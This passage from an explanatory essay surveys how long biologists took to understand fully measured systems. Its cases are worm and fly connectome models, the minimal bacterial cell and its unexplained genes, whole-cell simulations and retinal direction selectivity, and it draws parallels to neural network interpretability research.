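where $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$, $u_t$ is the stimulation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The matrix $W$ contains the weights. An entry can differ from zero only if the connectome has a synapse there, and the recordings determine its value. Neuron $j$ can still affect neuron $i$ without a direct connection, because signals can pass through the neurons between them. After two steps, the effect is $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{kj}$, which adds up all the routes through an intermediate neuron $k$.

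According to *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, the model predicted neurons' responses 92 percent as well as measurements from one group of worms predicted those from another. If the worm-to-worm score were 0.5, for example, the model would score 0.46, so the figure does not mean that the model predicted 92 percent of the worm's activity. The result is still close to the best anyone could expect from such variable data. Shuffling the connectome sharply reduced the model's performance, and adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve it.

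So the wiring was informative, but only once the researchers had measurements from which to infer the weights. They probably also needed a better fitting method, since Randi and colleagues had fitted strengths and signs to similar data without much success. The importance of wireless signaling is less clear. The model did well without representing it separately, but Creamer says it may be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of its effects.

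Even a good model of this kind does not yet explain the worm's behavior. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the work could be a significant advance, but added that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model. The researchers now have approximate weights for the neurons in the worm's head, but they still have to work out what those weights do. People who study language models start with the same problem.

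The structure of the wiring is also a limited guide to how the worm's neurons signal. Sophie Dvali and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that are closely linked in the connectome, and for groups that respond together when other neurons are stimulated. *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure* reports that the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct group in both. Elsewhere in the brain, the groups mostly did not match. The best-connected neurons in the wiring also did not tend to be the ones with the most functional connections.

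*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) instead tested the worm's wiring as a general-purpose computer. The study kept the connectome fixed and trained only a small added layer to read answers from it. Random networks of the same size often did better. This does not contradict Creamer's result, because a worm's wiring can be essential for predicting the activity of its neurons without being especially good at tasks that worms never face.

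### Why nobody has simulated the worm

OpenWorm, an open project to build a virtual *C. elegans*, has combined the wiring with the physics of the worm's body and the properties of its muscles and cells. Haspel and colleagues admire the project but argue that it could not succeed with the information available. Researchers cannot work backward from behavior to the connections, because many sets of connections produce the same behavior.

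Suppose, for example, that the first connection in a chain multiplies a signal by 2 and the second multiplies it by 3, so the output is six times the input. A chain that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, or by −2 and then by −3, gives the same output. The outputs differ only if someone stimulates or silences the neuron in the middle.

*DD002*, an OpenWorm design document from February 2026, sets a goal for the simulated nervous system of bringing the virtual worm's movement within 15 percent of measurements from real worms. This is a sensible engineering target, but a model could meet it for the wrong reasons. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked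 very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking could not be evidence that the model's nervous system was correct.

Researchers have made more progress with smaller models. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by signals from more than 100 others. The researchers fitted it to whole-brain recordings, and it reproduced the seemingly random switches between forward and backward movement. It is also simple enough for researchers to analyze what the gap junctions contribute, for example.

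To simulate the entire nervous system, Haspel and colleagues want to measure the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell. This is a rule for calculating a cell's activity from the past activity of all the cells that affect it, whether through synapses or wireless signals. To find it, researchers would have to stimulate many combinations of neurons while recording every neuron.

One proposal is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of being sensitive to light, so that most worms have a different set of one, two or three light-sensitive neurons. A machine would place the worms under a microscope ten at a time, stimulate those neurons with a flash of light, and record the results. Researchers would then map the wiring and key molecules of some of the same worms. They would use the data to fit a model of each neuron and connect the models to a simulated body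 and environment.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that they would need about 900,000 seconds of recordings, for instance 10 seconds from each of 90,000 worms. That is 250 hours, although the paper gives it as 250 days. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are. Even so, it suggests that the main obstacle is organizing the experiments rather than the recording time.

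Researchers have not yet collected these data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no large dataset that covered 90 percent of the neurons in the worm's whole body. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts the worm's movements from its neural activity. Each experiment recorded only some of the neurons, so the researchers had to assume that, given what the worm was doing, each neuron's activity was independent of the others'. This assumption works for predicting movement but leaves out how the neurons affect one another.

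### The faster sequel in the fruit fly

In 2024, researchers published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has nearly 140,000 neurons. Brenner had rejected the fruit fly as too complex. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a simulation of the whole brain. The simulation used the wiring and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether the neuron probably excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. All the neurons otherwise followed the same simple rule. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

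The fly's wiring diagram was useful within months, whereas the worm's took decades to produce comparable predictions about activity across the brain. This was partly because fly researchers had modern computers and could estimate from the start which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. They also already had tools for recording and controlling particular types of neuron, and knew a great deal about which neurons matter for which behaviors, so they could test a model's predictions quickly. For another 2024 model, researchers estimated the unknown properties of neurons in the fly's visual system by training a network with the fly's wiring to detect motion.

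These successes involve fairly direct routes from the senses to a response, like the touch circuit in the worm. A feeding reflex is easier to predict with a model that ignores most differences between neurons, and we should not expect such a model to do as well on behavior that depends on hunger, memory or earlier experience.

Researchers have since extended the map from the brain to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the complete central nervous system of a male fly, and Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, puts the count at about 166,700 neurons. Developers have used the data to build programs that play Doom and trade Bitcoin. The digital sphinx is a good reason not to conclude much from such demonstrations, since a trained layer between the connectome and the game can produce most of the behavior.

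*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) is less open to this objection, because without training there is less opportunity to fit the model to the desired behavior. But Tuthill and colleagues point out that many properties of the fly's neurons and body, and much about how the two interact, remain unknown. The fly models of 2026 are useful for suggesting which neurons to test next, but nobody has yet built one that reproduces the fly's full behavior through the mechanisms the fly uses.

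### How much of the delay was missing data

Brenner wrote his letter in 1963, and Randi and colleagues published their atlas in November 2023. For those 60 years, about 95 percent of the time since his letter, worm researchers lacked the wiring diagram, systematic measurements of what the wiring does, or both. Once they had both, they built a model in about a year that predicted the responses of neurons in the head nearly as well as the data allowed. If the goal is prediction, missing data can account for almost all of the delay.

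The 95 percent is an upper limit on what better data could have saved, because some of the delay had other causes. Emmons gives two reasons why the 1986 map took so long to exploit. Biologists first had to learn a great deal about genes and cells, which was mostly also a problem of missing data. The second reason is that many neuroscientists were uninterested. They studied learning and the electrical properties of neurons, usually in larger animals, and White felt that his 1983 talk on the wiring diagram "went down like a lead balloon". Researchers also had to find out what worms do before they could explain it.

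If the goal is explanation, we cannot yet calculate the share, because the work is unfinished. Researchers have had whole-brain recordings with identified neurons for only about five years, and the atlas for three. Explanations now seem to be coming faster. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* reports that MIT researchers have traced, across the entire nervous system, how a worm follows an odor, from detecting the smell to moving its muscles. They found that a chemical called tyramine lets the brain switch from one state to the next. Without it, the worm gets stuck in reverse or fails to make the turn it had planned.

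The worm is therefore poor evidence that understanding a fully measured network takes forty years, since nobody had a fully measured worm to study. It also isn't evidence that the remaining work will be quick. The worm has only 302 neurons and more than a thousand laboratories study it, yet 26 types of interneuron still have no known function.

Haspel and colleagues propose a test for whether the worm has been reverse engineered. A single model should reproduce all of the worm's basic behaviors, including crawling, feeding, egg-laying and mating, and should still match real worms when researchers change the conditions or interfere with neurons. Hundreds of simulated worms should also vary as much as hundreds of real ones. The test leaves out learning, which would require much longer experiments.

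Such a model would still be only a simulation, like a copied neural network. Haspel and colleagues regard it as a first step towards describing the worm's activity in terms such as memory and decision-making. In a stricter test, researchers would write down what each type of neuron contributes to each behavior, then use that description, without running the simulation, to predict what a worm will do when they silence a new combination of neurons. Biologists could do something like this for gentle touch by 1985, but they cannot yet do it for the whole worm.

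## Whether a complete parts list explains a cell: from genome sequence to gene function

Worm biologists spent decades collecting data that their map left out. Geneticists began with a better record, because a genome sequence is exact and a bacterium's sequence includes every gene it has. The first complete sequences of free-living organisms date from 1995. Yet in October 2026, Emily Hagens of Stanford University wrote in an abstract for the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Minimal Cell Workshop* that people still don't fully understand the essential functions of any natural cell.

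The best-known sequencing effort, the Human Genome Project, ran from 1990 to 2003. When President Clinton announced a draft in 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionize the treatment of most diseases. Some benefits came quickly, and geneticists can now trace thousands of inherited diseases to particular genes. But the sequence alone did not explain what each part of the genome does. Many biologists had guessed that humans have about 100,000 genes. Only about 20,000 turned out to code for proteins, and the coding sequences make up less than 2 percent of the DNA. Researchers did not finish reading the most repetitive 8 percent of the genome until 2022.

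### From a sequence to a function

To explain what a gene does, researchers usually have to find it, guess its function from similar genes, see what happens when they break it, and test its protein in the laboratory.

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a cell reads a protein-coding gene three letters at a time, using a code that biologists worked out in the 1960s. Three of the 64 possible triplets mean "stop". In random DNA, the chance that $n$ triplets in a row contain no stop is

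$$\left(\frac{61}{64}\right)^n$$

The chance that 300 random triplets, a typical length for a bacterial gene, contain no stop signal is less than one in a million, so a stretch that long without one is almost certainly a gene. For 20 triplets the chance is 38 percent, so a program cannot easily tell a very short gene from an accident. *OpenProt* describes very short working genes in RNA, the copies that cells make of their DNA, that earlier researchers had classed as noncoding. Some of them help to regulate calcium or insulin. Researchers can miss longer genes too. *Combination of Proteogenomics with Peptide De Novo Sequencing Identifies New Genes* reports evidence for 104 protein-coding genes missing from the third version of a fungus's genome. Researchers detected 18 of the proteins only on the seventh day of growth, when the fungus was producing mature fruiting bodies.

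Once researchers have found a gene, they search databases for related genes with a known function, because related genes often do similar things. This is fast, but *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (Antczak, Michaelis and Wass, 2019) reports that fewer than 1 percent of proteins have annotations based on experiments. Nearly all the others rest on inference, so a mistake can spread from one database entry to the next. A gene can also lose its ancestor's function and acquire another. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a bacterial protein that resembles a toxin. All four of the amino acids the toxin needs to work have changed, so this protein is probably harmless, yet the bacterium dies without it.

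Researchers can find out whether a gene matters by breaking it. In bacteria, they can test the whole genome at once with transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random places. If none of the surviving cells has an insertion in a particular gene, the bacterium probably cannot live without that gene. But a gene with insertions can still be essential. In *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019) found many insertions in the last quarter of a gene that the cell certainly needs, presumably because the damaged gene still worked.

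Breaking a gene often has no obvious effect. The Keio collection contains 3,985 strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each missing one gene but still able to grow. *Exploring the Glucose Fluxotype of the E. coli y-ome Using High-Resolution Fluxomics* counts 1,563 of these missing genes for which there was no evidence of function. Some of them may matter only when a cell is short of food or surrounded by other species. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* points out that pure laboratory cultures do not reproduce an organism's natural surroundings.

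When disabling a gene kills the cell, researchers learn only that the cell needs that gene. To find out what the gene's protein does, they usually have to make the protein, purify it and test it with candidate molecules one at a time. Each protein needs its own experiments, and proteins in the cell's membrane are particularly hard to purify. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues suggested experiments to identify several missing transporters, proteins that carry molecules into or out of the cell. Seven years later, Mushegian and colleagues proposed a candidate for one of them, but could not tell whether it carries sugars or the building blocks of DNA.

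### How many genes remain unexplained

*E. coli* is probably the organism that biologists know best. They published its genome in 1997. Twenty-two years later, *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,600 genes, out of 4,623, that lacked experimental evidence of function. The paper calls this group the y-ome, because biologists give such genes provisional names beginning with "y". Only 111 of them had no evidence of any kind, while the rest had at least some indirect evidence.

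In *Hidden in plain sight*, Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019) used a looser standard. For humans and two species of yeast, they checked whether databases described each protein's biological role at all. About 20 percent of proteins had no informative description, even though these organisms are well studied. Many of these proteins occur in both yeast and humans, so they probably do something basic. Wood and colleagues also found that the discovery of proteins' roles had slowed after the first decade of genome sequencing.

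The function of noncoding DNA is even harder to determine, because researchers disagree about what counts as a function. Some noncoding DNA controls genes, like the DNA switch in the lac operon of *E. coli*. In 2012, the ENCODE project reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the human genome. It counted a piece of DNA if, for example, a cell copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it in at least one of the 147 cell types studied.

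Critics such as the biologist Dan Graur replied that cells do many things to their DNA that make no difference to the organism. If a stretch of DNA matters, natural selection should remove many of the mutations that damage it. In 2014, researchers at Oxford estimated from signs of this selection that only about 8 percent of the human genome is functional. Onions also have about five times as much DNA as people, and they seem unlikely to need it all. The 8 percent could be too low, since DNA that became useful recently has had little time to show signs of selection. But ENCODE's definition still seems far too generous for identifying which parts matter.

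### A cell with as few genes as possible

Researchers at JCVI wanted a cell so simple that they could work out the function of every gene. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats that already has few genes. By 2010 they had made a near copy of its genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then grew under the control of the new DNA. This synthetic genome had 901 genes.

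In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues first designed a shortened bacterial genome from published knowledge and a limited set of transposon data. To make errors easier to locate, they divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments were unchanged. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and these grew poorly.

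The researchers had treated some genes as dispensable because cells survived without them, although those cells grew slowly. They identified these genes by letting cells with different insertions compete for more than 40 generations. Each of the eight segments in the revised design worked in an otherwise unchanged cell, but a cell with all eight died. The biggest problem was redundancy. If two genes provide the same essential function, a cell can lose either of them but not both, so testing one gene at a time makes both look unnecessary. Testing every pair would solve this, but 901 genes form 405,450 pairs.

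After restoring some genes and removing others, the team produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow independently. Its population doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for the original.

This is much like the faithfulness test that interpretability researchers use for circuits. Hutchison and colleagues removed nearly half of the genes, and the rest still produced the behavior, though more slowly. But they could not assign a specific function to 149 of the remaining 473 genes. They had a general idea of what 84 of these do, and no idea about the other 65. Researchers can therefore identify a sufficient and nearly minimal set of parts without being able to explain nearly a third of it. The same could be true of the 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be nearly sufficient for subject-verb agreement.

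The number of unexplained genes has fallen since 2016, though partly because researchers have counted different things. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed functions for some of them by asking what an engineer would need to build a cell. In 2019, Antczak and colleagues used computer predictions to assign functions to 66 of the 149. In 2021, John Glass of JCVI told BioWorld that 85 to 100 genes were still unknown, including partly explained ones, such as a likely transporter whose cargo nobody had identified. Bianchi, Pelletier and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the Complete Functional Characterization of a Minimal Bacterial Proteome*, put the number at about 90 of the 452 protein-coding genes in JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier version of the cell with 19 genes restored.

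In August 2026, Mushegian and colleagues looked at the 56 proteins in syn3.0 for which the 2016 studies offered no useful clue. They found informative similarities to known proteins for 16, which leaves 40. We should compare those 40 with the 65 complete unknowns of 2016, not with all 149. If every prediction is right, researchers have made at least some progress on 25 genes in ten years, and at that rate they would have a first clue about the last one in about 2042. Progress could easily slow down, because the remaining proteins tend to lack recognizable relatives or sit in membranes, as Antczak and colleagues found, but better software could speed it up.

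The existing predictions are not very secure either. Mushegian and colleagues compared theirs with several earlier attempts, and more than one of those had annotated only three of the same proteins. A different program found similar resemblances for some proteins but often suggested a different function. For example, it suggested that the possible sugar transporter carried a vitamin.

Experiments can settle such questions, but the answer may apply only to one version of the cell. Syn3.0 cells grow into irregular shapes and sizes. JCVI reports that researchers restored normal division by adding seven genes, including the well-known division genes *ftsZ* and *sepF* and five whose roles were completely unknown. But in October 2026, Alejandro Serrano Sánchez and colleagues reported that when they deleted *ftsZ* from syn3A, most cells stayed round and about the same size. These cells must have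 another way to divide, so simply calling *ftsZ* a gene that the cell needs for division would be misleading.

### Simulating a whole cell

Simulations let biologists check whether the known functions of genes are enough to produce a working cell. In 2012, Markus Covert's group at Stanford published the first simulation to include every gene of known function in an organism. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes, and divided its activities into 28 modules, such as copying DNA or making proteins. For each simulated second, the modules ran separately and then updated a shared record of the cell's molecules. The researchers took the numbers for the simulation from more than 900 publications. For 79 percent of the genes, the simulation correctly predicted whether the cell could live without that gene.

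Breuer and colleagues used a simpler method for syn3A, covering only metabolism, the chemical reactions that provide the cell with energy and materials. Let $v$ be a list of the rates of all the reactions. The table $S$ records how many molecules of each substance every reaction makes or uses up. The method, known as flux balance analysis, searches for the rates that give the fastest growth while satisfying

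$$Sv = 0, \qquad v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max}$$

The equation means that the cell uses up each substance exactly as fast as it produces it or takes it in. Researchers imitate the loss of a gene by setting the rates of the reactions that depend on it to zero and checking whether growth is still possible.

The syn3A model has 338 reactions involving 155 genes, about a third of the cell's genes. Its predictions of which genes are essential had a correlation of 0.59 with the results of the transposon experiments, where 0 would be no better than chance and 1 would be perfect. Because the model assumes that everything is in balance, it cannot show how the cell changes over time.

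Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), dropped this assumption and simulated how the amounts of different molecules rise and fall. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), simulated a full life cycle in three dimensions, from the copying of DNA to the division of the cell. Simulating a 105-minute cycle takes six days of computing, according to *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026). The average length of the simulated cycles was within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced how long RNA molecules last and the cell's number of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins.

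This is impressive, but not all of the agreement counts as prediction, because the researchers repeatedly refined the model by comparing it with experiments and used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grows. Some measurements of this cell are also still missing. For example, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, which builds on the model, uses a DNA copying speed based on measurements from a related species.

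The model also simplifies the chemistry by averaging over the motion of individual molecules instead of following every atom. According to an abstract from the October workshop, whole-cell models of syn3A have not yet included allosteric regulation, in which a molecule attaches to an enzyme and changes how fast it works. In a model of the cell's metabolism, small changes in glucose could cause abrupt jumps from one state to another. When Marina de la Fuente García and colleagues added this regulation for two enzymes, the jumps became less abrupt.

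Breuer and colleagues counted 30 genes in syn3A that have unclear functions but are essential, meaning that the cell dies if it loses any one of them. The simulated cell divides on time even though its designers could not include these unknown functions. A realistic cell cycle is therefore a weak test of whether a model contains everything that keeps the cell alive, just as realistic walking was a weak test of the simulated fly with a worm's nervous system.

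### Genes that nobody studies

Some genes are mysterious mainly because few people have studied them. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reported in 2014 that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues predicted how many papers scientists had published on a human gene, and how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on it, using only a small set of the gene's chemical, physical and biological properties and knowledge about related genes in laboratory organisms. This suggests that researchers often choose genes that are convenient to study, and that later researchers study the same genes.

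Researchers still favor familiar genes, even though modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that neglected genes often turn up in the results, but researchers return to familiar ones when they summarize and write up their findings. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same habit in 2020. Genome-wide studies had identified human genes that might matter in the disease, but researchers mostly ignored those that had not been widely studied before the pandemic.

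In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Arcot Jayaram and colleagues (2023) deliberately studied neglected genes. They created the Unknome database, which ranks proteins by how little is known about them, and chose 260 obscure genes that flies share with humans. They then reduced the activity of each gene in flies. For some genes this killed the flies, and for others it affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress. Researchers could probably have discovered many of these effects years earlier, since the methods were not new.

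Neglect cannot explain the whole gap. The team that built the minimal cell set out to understand every gene in it, and the list was short and nearly every gene on it mattered, but they still could not work out what dozens of the genes do. More attention might have helped here too. JCVI says over 40 laboratories use its synthetic cells, but some are developing vaccines or studying liver regeneration rather than looking for the functions of unknown genes.

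Interpretability researchers can avoid some of this delay because a program can run the same test on every neuron in a network, including those that few people study. They still have to choose which results to investigate further, and could easily keep favoring the same few neurons.

### Predictions without mechanisms

Biologists increasingly use neural networks to predict what a DNA sequence does. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes a DNA sequence of up to a million letters and predicts thousands of measurements, including how much RNA different cell types make from each part of the sequence and where proteins attach to it. Researchers can estimate the effect of a mutation by running the model with and without it. This is especially useful for mutations in noncoding DNA, whose effects can't be predicted from the genetic code. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome partly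 on ENCODE's data, which are useful for this even if ENCODE's claim that 80 percent of the genome is functional is wrong.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaGenome on mutations from patients with leukemia, and the model predicted that they would activate a nearby gene, TAL1, by creating a new place for a particular protein to attach. Biologists had already worked out this mechanism by experiment, so they could recognize it in the predictions. For an unfamiliar mutation, the same output would be a good hypothesis that someone would still have to test. The model also has trouble with DNA switches that lie more than 100,000 letters from the gene they control, and it does not predict what a change in RNA will do to the whole organism. Since AlphaGenome is itself a neural network, biologists who want to know how it reached a prediction have to do interpretability research as well.

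Doctors have long been able to make some predictions from DNA without knowing the mechanism. In 1993, researchers found the gene that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The gene contains a repeated three-letter DNA sequence, and a person with 40 or more repeats will almost certainly develop the disease if they live long enough. Laboratories can count the repeats, but more than thirty years later, researchers are still working out how the extra ones kill nerve cells.

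## How long one well-defined computation took: direction selectivity in the retina

Most interpretability researchers study one small piece of a model's behavior, such as how it gets from Dallas to Austin, so the years biologists have spent on whole worms and whole cells may be the wrong comparison. Direction selectivity is closer in scale. Some cells in the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, fire when an image moves one way and stay silent when it moves the other. Horace Barlow and R. M. Hill reported such cells in rabbits in 1963. Biologists had a good outline of the computation by 1965, but they did not find the wiring behind it until 2011, and in 2026 they still disagree about what each part contributes.

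In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells, whose fibers run to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Each ganglion cell has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which light can make it fire. A direction-selective cell fires when something crosses this patch in its "preferred" direction, but hardly at all in the opposite, "null" direction. The light-sensitive cells have no such preference, so the retina must compute the direction somewhere between them and the ganglion cell's output.

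### An outline in two years

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, first ruled out some simpler explanations. The eye's optics were not responsible, because the cells still responded differently to the two directions when lenses threw the image far out of focus, and two cells with receptive fields in the same place could prefer opposite directions. The cells also responded no faster at one side of the receptive field than at the other.

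The researchers then lit two stationary spots one after the other to test whether the order alone mattered. The results were confusing because they had always placed the spots at least about one degree apart. When they moved an edge behind narrower and narrower slits, a cell's response still depended on direction when the edge moved only about a quarter of a degree, almost anywhere in a receptive field several degrees wide. The cell was apparently collecting signals from a dozen or more small units, each comparing two neighboring points.

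With the lights closer together, the order mattered a lot. In one test, the two slits of light were 17 arcminutes (about 0.28 degrees) apart. One slit alone produced an average of 5.1 nerve impulses and the other 3.2, for a total of 8.3. Both slits in the null order produced only 1.6, so the first must have inhibited the response to the second. In the preferred order they produced 13.9, so there was some extra excitation too. Barlow and Levick thought the excitation was less important than the inhibition. In this test the two were almost equal in size, with the excitation slightly smaller, but only the inhibition persisted at wider separations.

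They did much of this by moving cards by hand and judging the responses by ear over a loudspeaker. In *William Russell Levick (1931–2022)*, Thibos and Cleland quote Levick recalling Cambridge physiology as a matter of "Meccano sets, mirrors, aircraft glue and imagination". For this step, researchers had mainly needed an idea about where to put the lights.

### Two ways to detect motion

Barlow and Levick proposed that delayed inhibition blocks the response to motion in the null direction. Suppose a spot takes 50 milliseconds to travel between two points, A on the left and B on the right. Each point sends the ganglion cell an excitatory signal that lasts 20 milliseconds. B also sends inhibition sideways into A's pathway. This inhibition arrives after 30 milliseconds and lasts 70. A sends no inhibition to B.

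| Movement | A lights up | B lights up | Inhibition in A's pathway | A's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0 ms | 50 ms | 80–150 ms | Gets through |
| Right to left | 50 ms | 0 ms | 30–100 ms | Blocked |
| Right to left, with a 200 ms pause | 250 ms | 0 ms | 30–100 ms | Gets through |

The inhibition comes too late when the spot moves right, but in time when it moves left. B's own signal gets through in all three cases, but in a longer row of points, a neighbor on B's right would block it in the same way. The delay is not necessary if the inhibition lasts longer than the excitation.

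The last row of the table matches behavior Barlow and Levick saw in real cells. A spot that moved steadily in the null direction produced no impulses, but if the spot stopped partway, the cell fired a burst when the spot started moving again. Very slow movement in the null direction also made the cell fire, presumably because the inhibition had faded before the spot reached the next point.

An earlier scheme already existed. In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt had proposed one to explain how beetles respond to moving patterns. It delays the signal from one point by a time $\tau$, multiplies it by the current signal from the other point, and subtracts the mirror image:

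$$R(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - A(t)\,B(t-\tau)$$

If $\tau$ is 50 milliseconds, A's delayed signal coincides with B's when the spot moves right, so $R$ is positive. When the spot moves left, the second product is positive instead, and $R$ is negative. A brief flash at a single point gives zero, because one factor in each product is always zero. A veto detector, by contrast, responds to a single flash, because it fires unless it is inhibited. *Representation of motion onset and offset in an augmented Barlow-Levick model* draws the same contrast. The rabbit's cells responded to single flashes, which was one reason Barlow and Levick preferred the veto.

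### Finding the cells

Barlow and Levick wrongly guessed that horizontal cells carry the inhibition to bipolar cells, though they called this provisional. They also mentioned that the inhibition might act on individual branches of the ganglion cell itself, which was closer to the truth. But according to Thibos and Cleland, researchers took more than thirty years to locate the relevant synapses on those branches.

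The main candidate was the starburst amacrine cell, whose dendrites (the branches of a nerve cell) spread out from its center like spokes. *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* (Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk, 2011) cites experiments from 1978 and 1995 showing that ganglion cells lose their direction selectivity when a drug blocks GABA, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit each other. By 1992, researchers knew that starburst cells release GABA. But a 2002 press release, innovations-report's *UC Berkeley scientists detail neural circuit that lets eye detect directional motion*, mentions a then-recent paper suggesting that starburst cells were not crucial.

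In 2001, Yoshida and colleagues tested this by killing only the starburst cells with an immunotoxin, a poison attached to an antibody that recognizes the target cells. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* recounts that the ganglion cells stopped distinguishing between directions and the animals' eyes no longer followed moving patterns. So starburst cells were necessary, but the experiment could not show whether they computed the direction themselves or only supplied inhibition that something else controlled.

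Euler, Detwiler and Denk answered that question in 2002 by measuring calcium in the dendrites of starburst cells while patterns moved across the retina. Calcium rose more when the motion ran from the center of the cell towards the tip of a dendrite than when it ran inward. A single cell therefore contains many small motion detectors pointing in different directions. They used a two-photon microscope, which makes a dye glow with infrared light that hardly disturbs the light-sensitive cells. Denk had helped introduce this microscope in 1990, and he and Detwiler had published the first such recordings from an intact retina in 1999, about three years before the starburst result.

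That same year, *Mechanisms and circuitry underlying directional selectivity in the retina* (Fried, Münch and Werblin, 2002) showed how ganglion cells use these detectors. Each ganglion cell receives inhibition from starburst dendrites that point in its null direction, but not from those that point in its preferred direction. This step also required a new technique, which the team had developed to measure a ganglion cell's input as well as its firing.

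### Tracing the connections

Starburst cells on a ganglion cell's null side clearly inhibited it more strongly than those on the other side. They might have had more synapses, or the same number of stronger ones. Earlier researchers had tried to count the contacts under light microscopes and got contradictory results. Briggman and colleagues found that this was hard because two cells can appear to touch when a sheet of another cell, much too thin to see with ordinary light, lies between them.

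Briggman and colleagues first recorded from 634 cells in a mouse's retina while bars of light moved in eight directions. Twenty-five were the kind of direction-selective cell they wanted. They then put the same tissue in an electron microscope with a built-in cutting blade, which photographed the surface, shaved off 23 millionths of a millimeter, and repeated this 13,000 times. They needed the recordings because nobody can tell a ganglion cell's preferred direction from its shape.

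They traced six ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells through the images and found 831 synapses between them. Starburst cells on the null side made 524 of these, cells on the preferred side made 41, and cells in between made the rest. The direction of the individual dendrite mattered more than the position of its cell. The asymmetry that Barlow and Levick had inferred was visible in the wiring, though in different cells from the ones they had proposed.

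xcorr's *Connectomics in the retina* (2012) calls this "a lot of work for a pretty straightforward result". The work did more than confirm what people expected, since it counted against models in which starburst cells on the preferred side excite the ganglion cell directly. But it certainly took a lot of labor. Denk and Horstmann had described the automated microscope in 2004, seven years earlier, and Briggman and colleagues thank 21 people for tracing cells.

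The next question was why a starburst dendrite prefers outward motion. Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, used the 2011 images again to trace 195 bipolar cells and 79 starburst cells. One type of bipolar cell mostly touched the dendrites near the starburst cell's center, while another mostly touched them farther out. Other researchers had already found that the near type responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than the far type.

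Suppose the near input is 75 milliseconds slower than the far one, and a spot takes 75 milliseconds to travel between them. If the spot moves outward, it reaches the slower input first, so both signals arrive together and add up. If it moves inward, the signals arrive 150 milliseconds apart. This mechanism resembles Hassenstein and Reichardt's scheme more than Barlow and Levick's, although Kim and colleagues' full model combines the two. Their stain did not show synapses clearly, so they inferred the wiring from how much of each cell's surface touched the other.

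The images for this study already existed, so the researchers mainly needed the idea, the timing measurements and people to do the tracing. Software, paid workers and players of EyeWire, an online game in which people color in neurons, each did part of the tracing. More than 100,000 people signed up for the game, and the top 100 players did about half of the work in it.

### What is still disputed

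Biologists now broadly agree on the connections between starburst and ganglion cells, but not on how much each mechanism contributes. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) removed the directional preference of the starburst dendrites without killing the cells. The ganglion cells were almost as selective as before. Starburst cells also release acetylcholine, which excites ganglion cells, and differences in timing between this excitation and the inhibition were apparently enough to distinguish directions. So the retina has at least two mechanisms that normally work together, and disabling one can make it look less important than it is, as with redundant genes.

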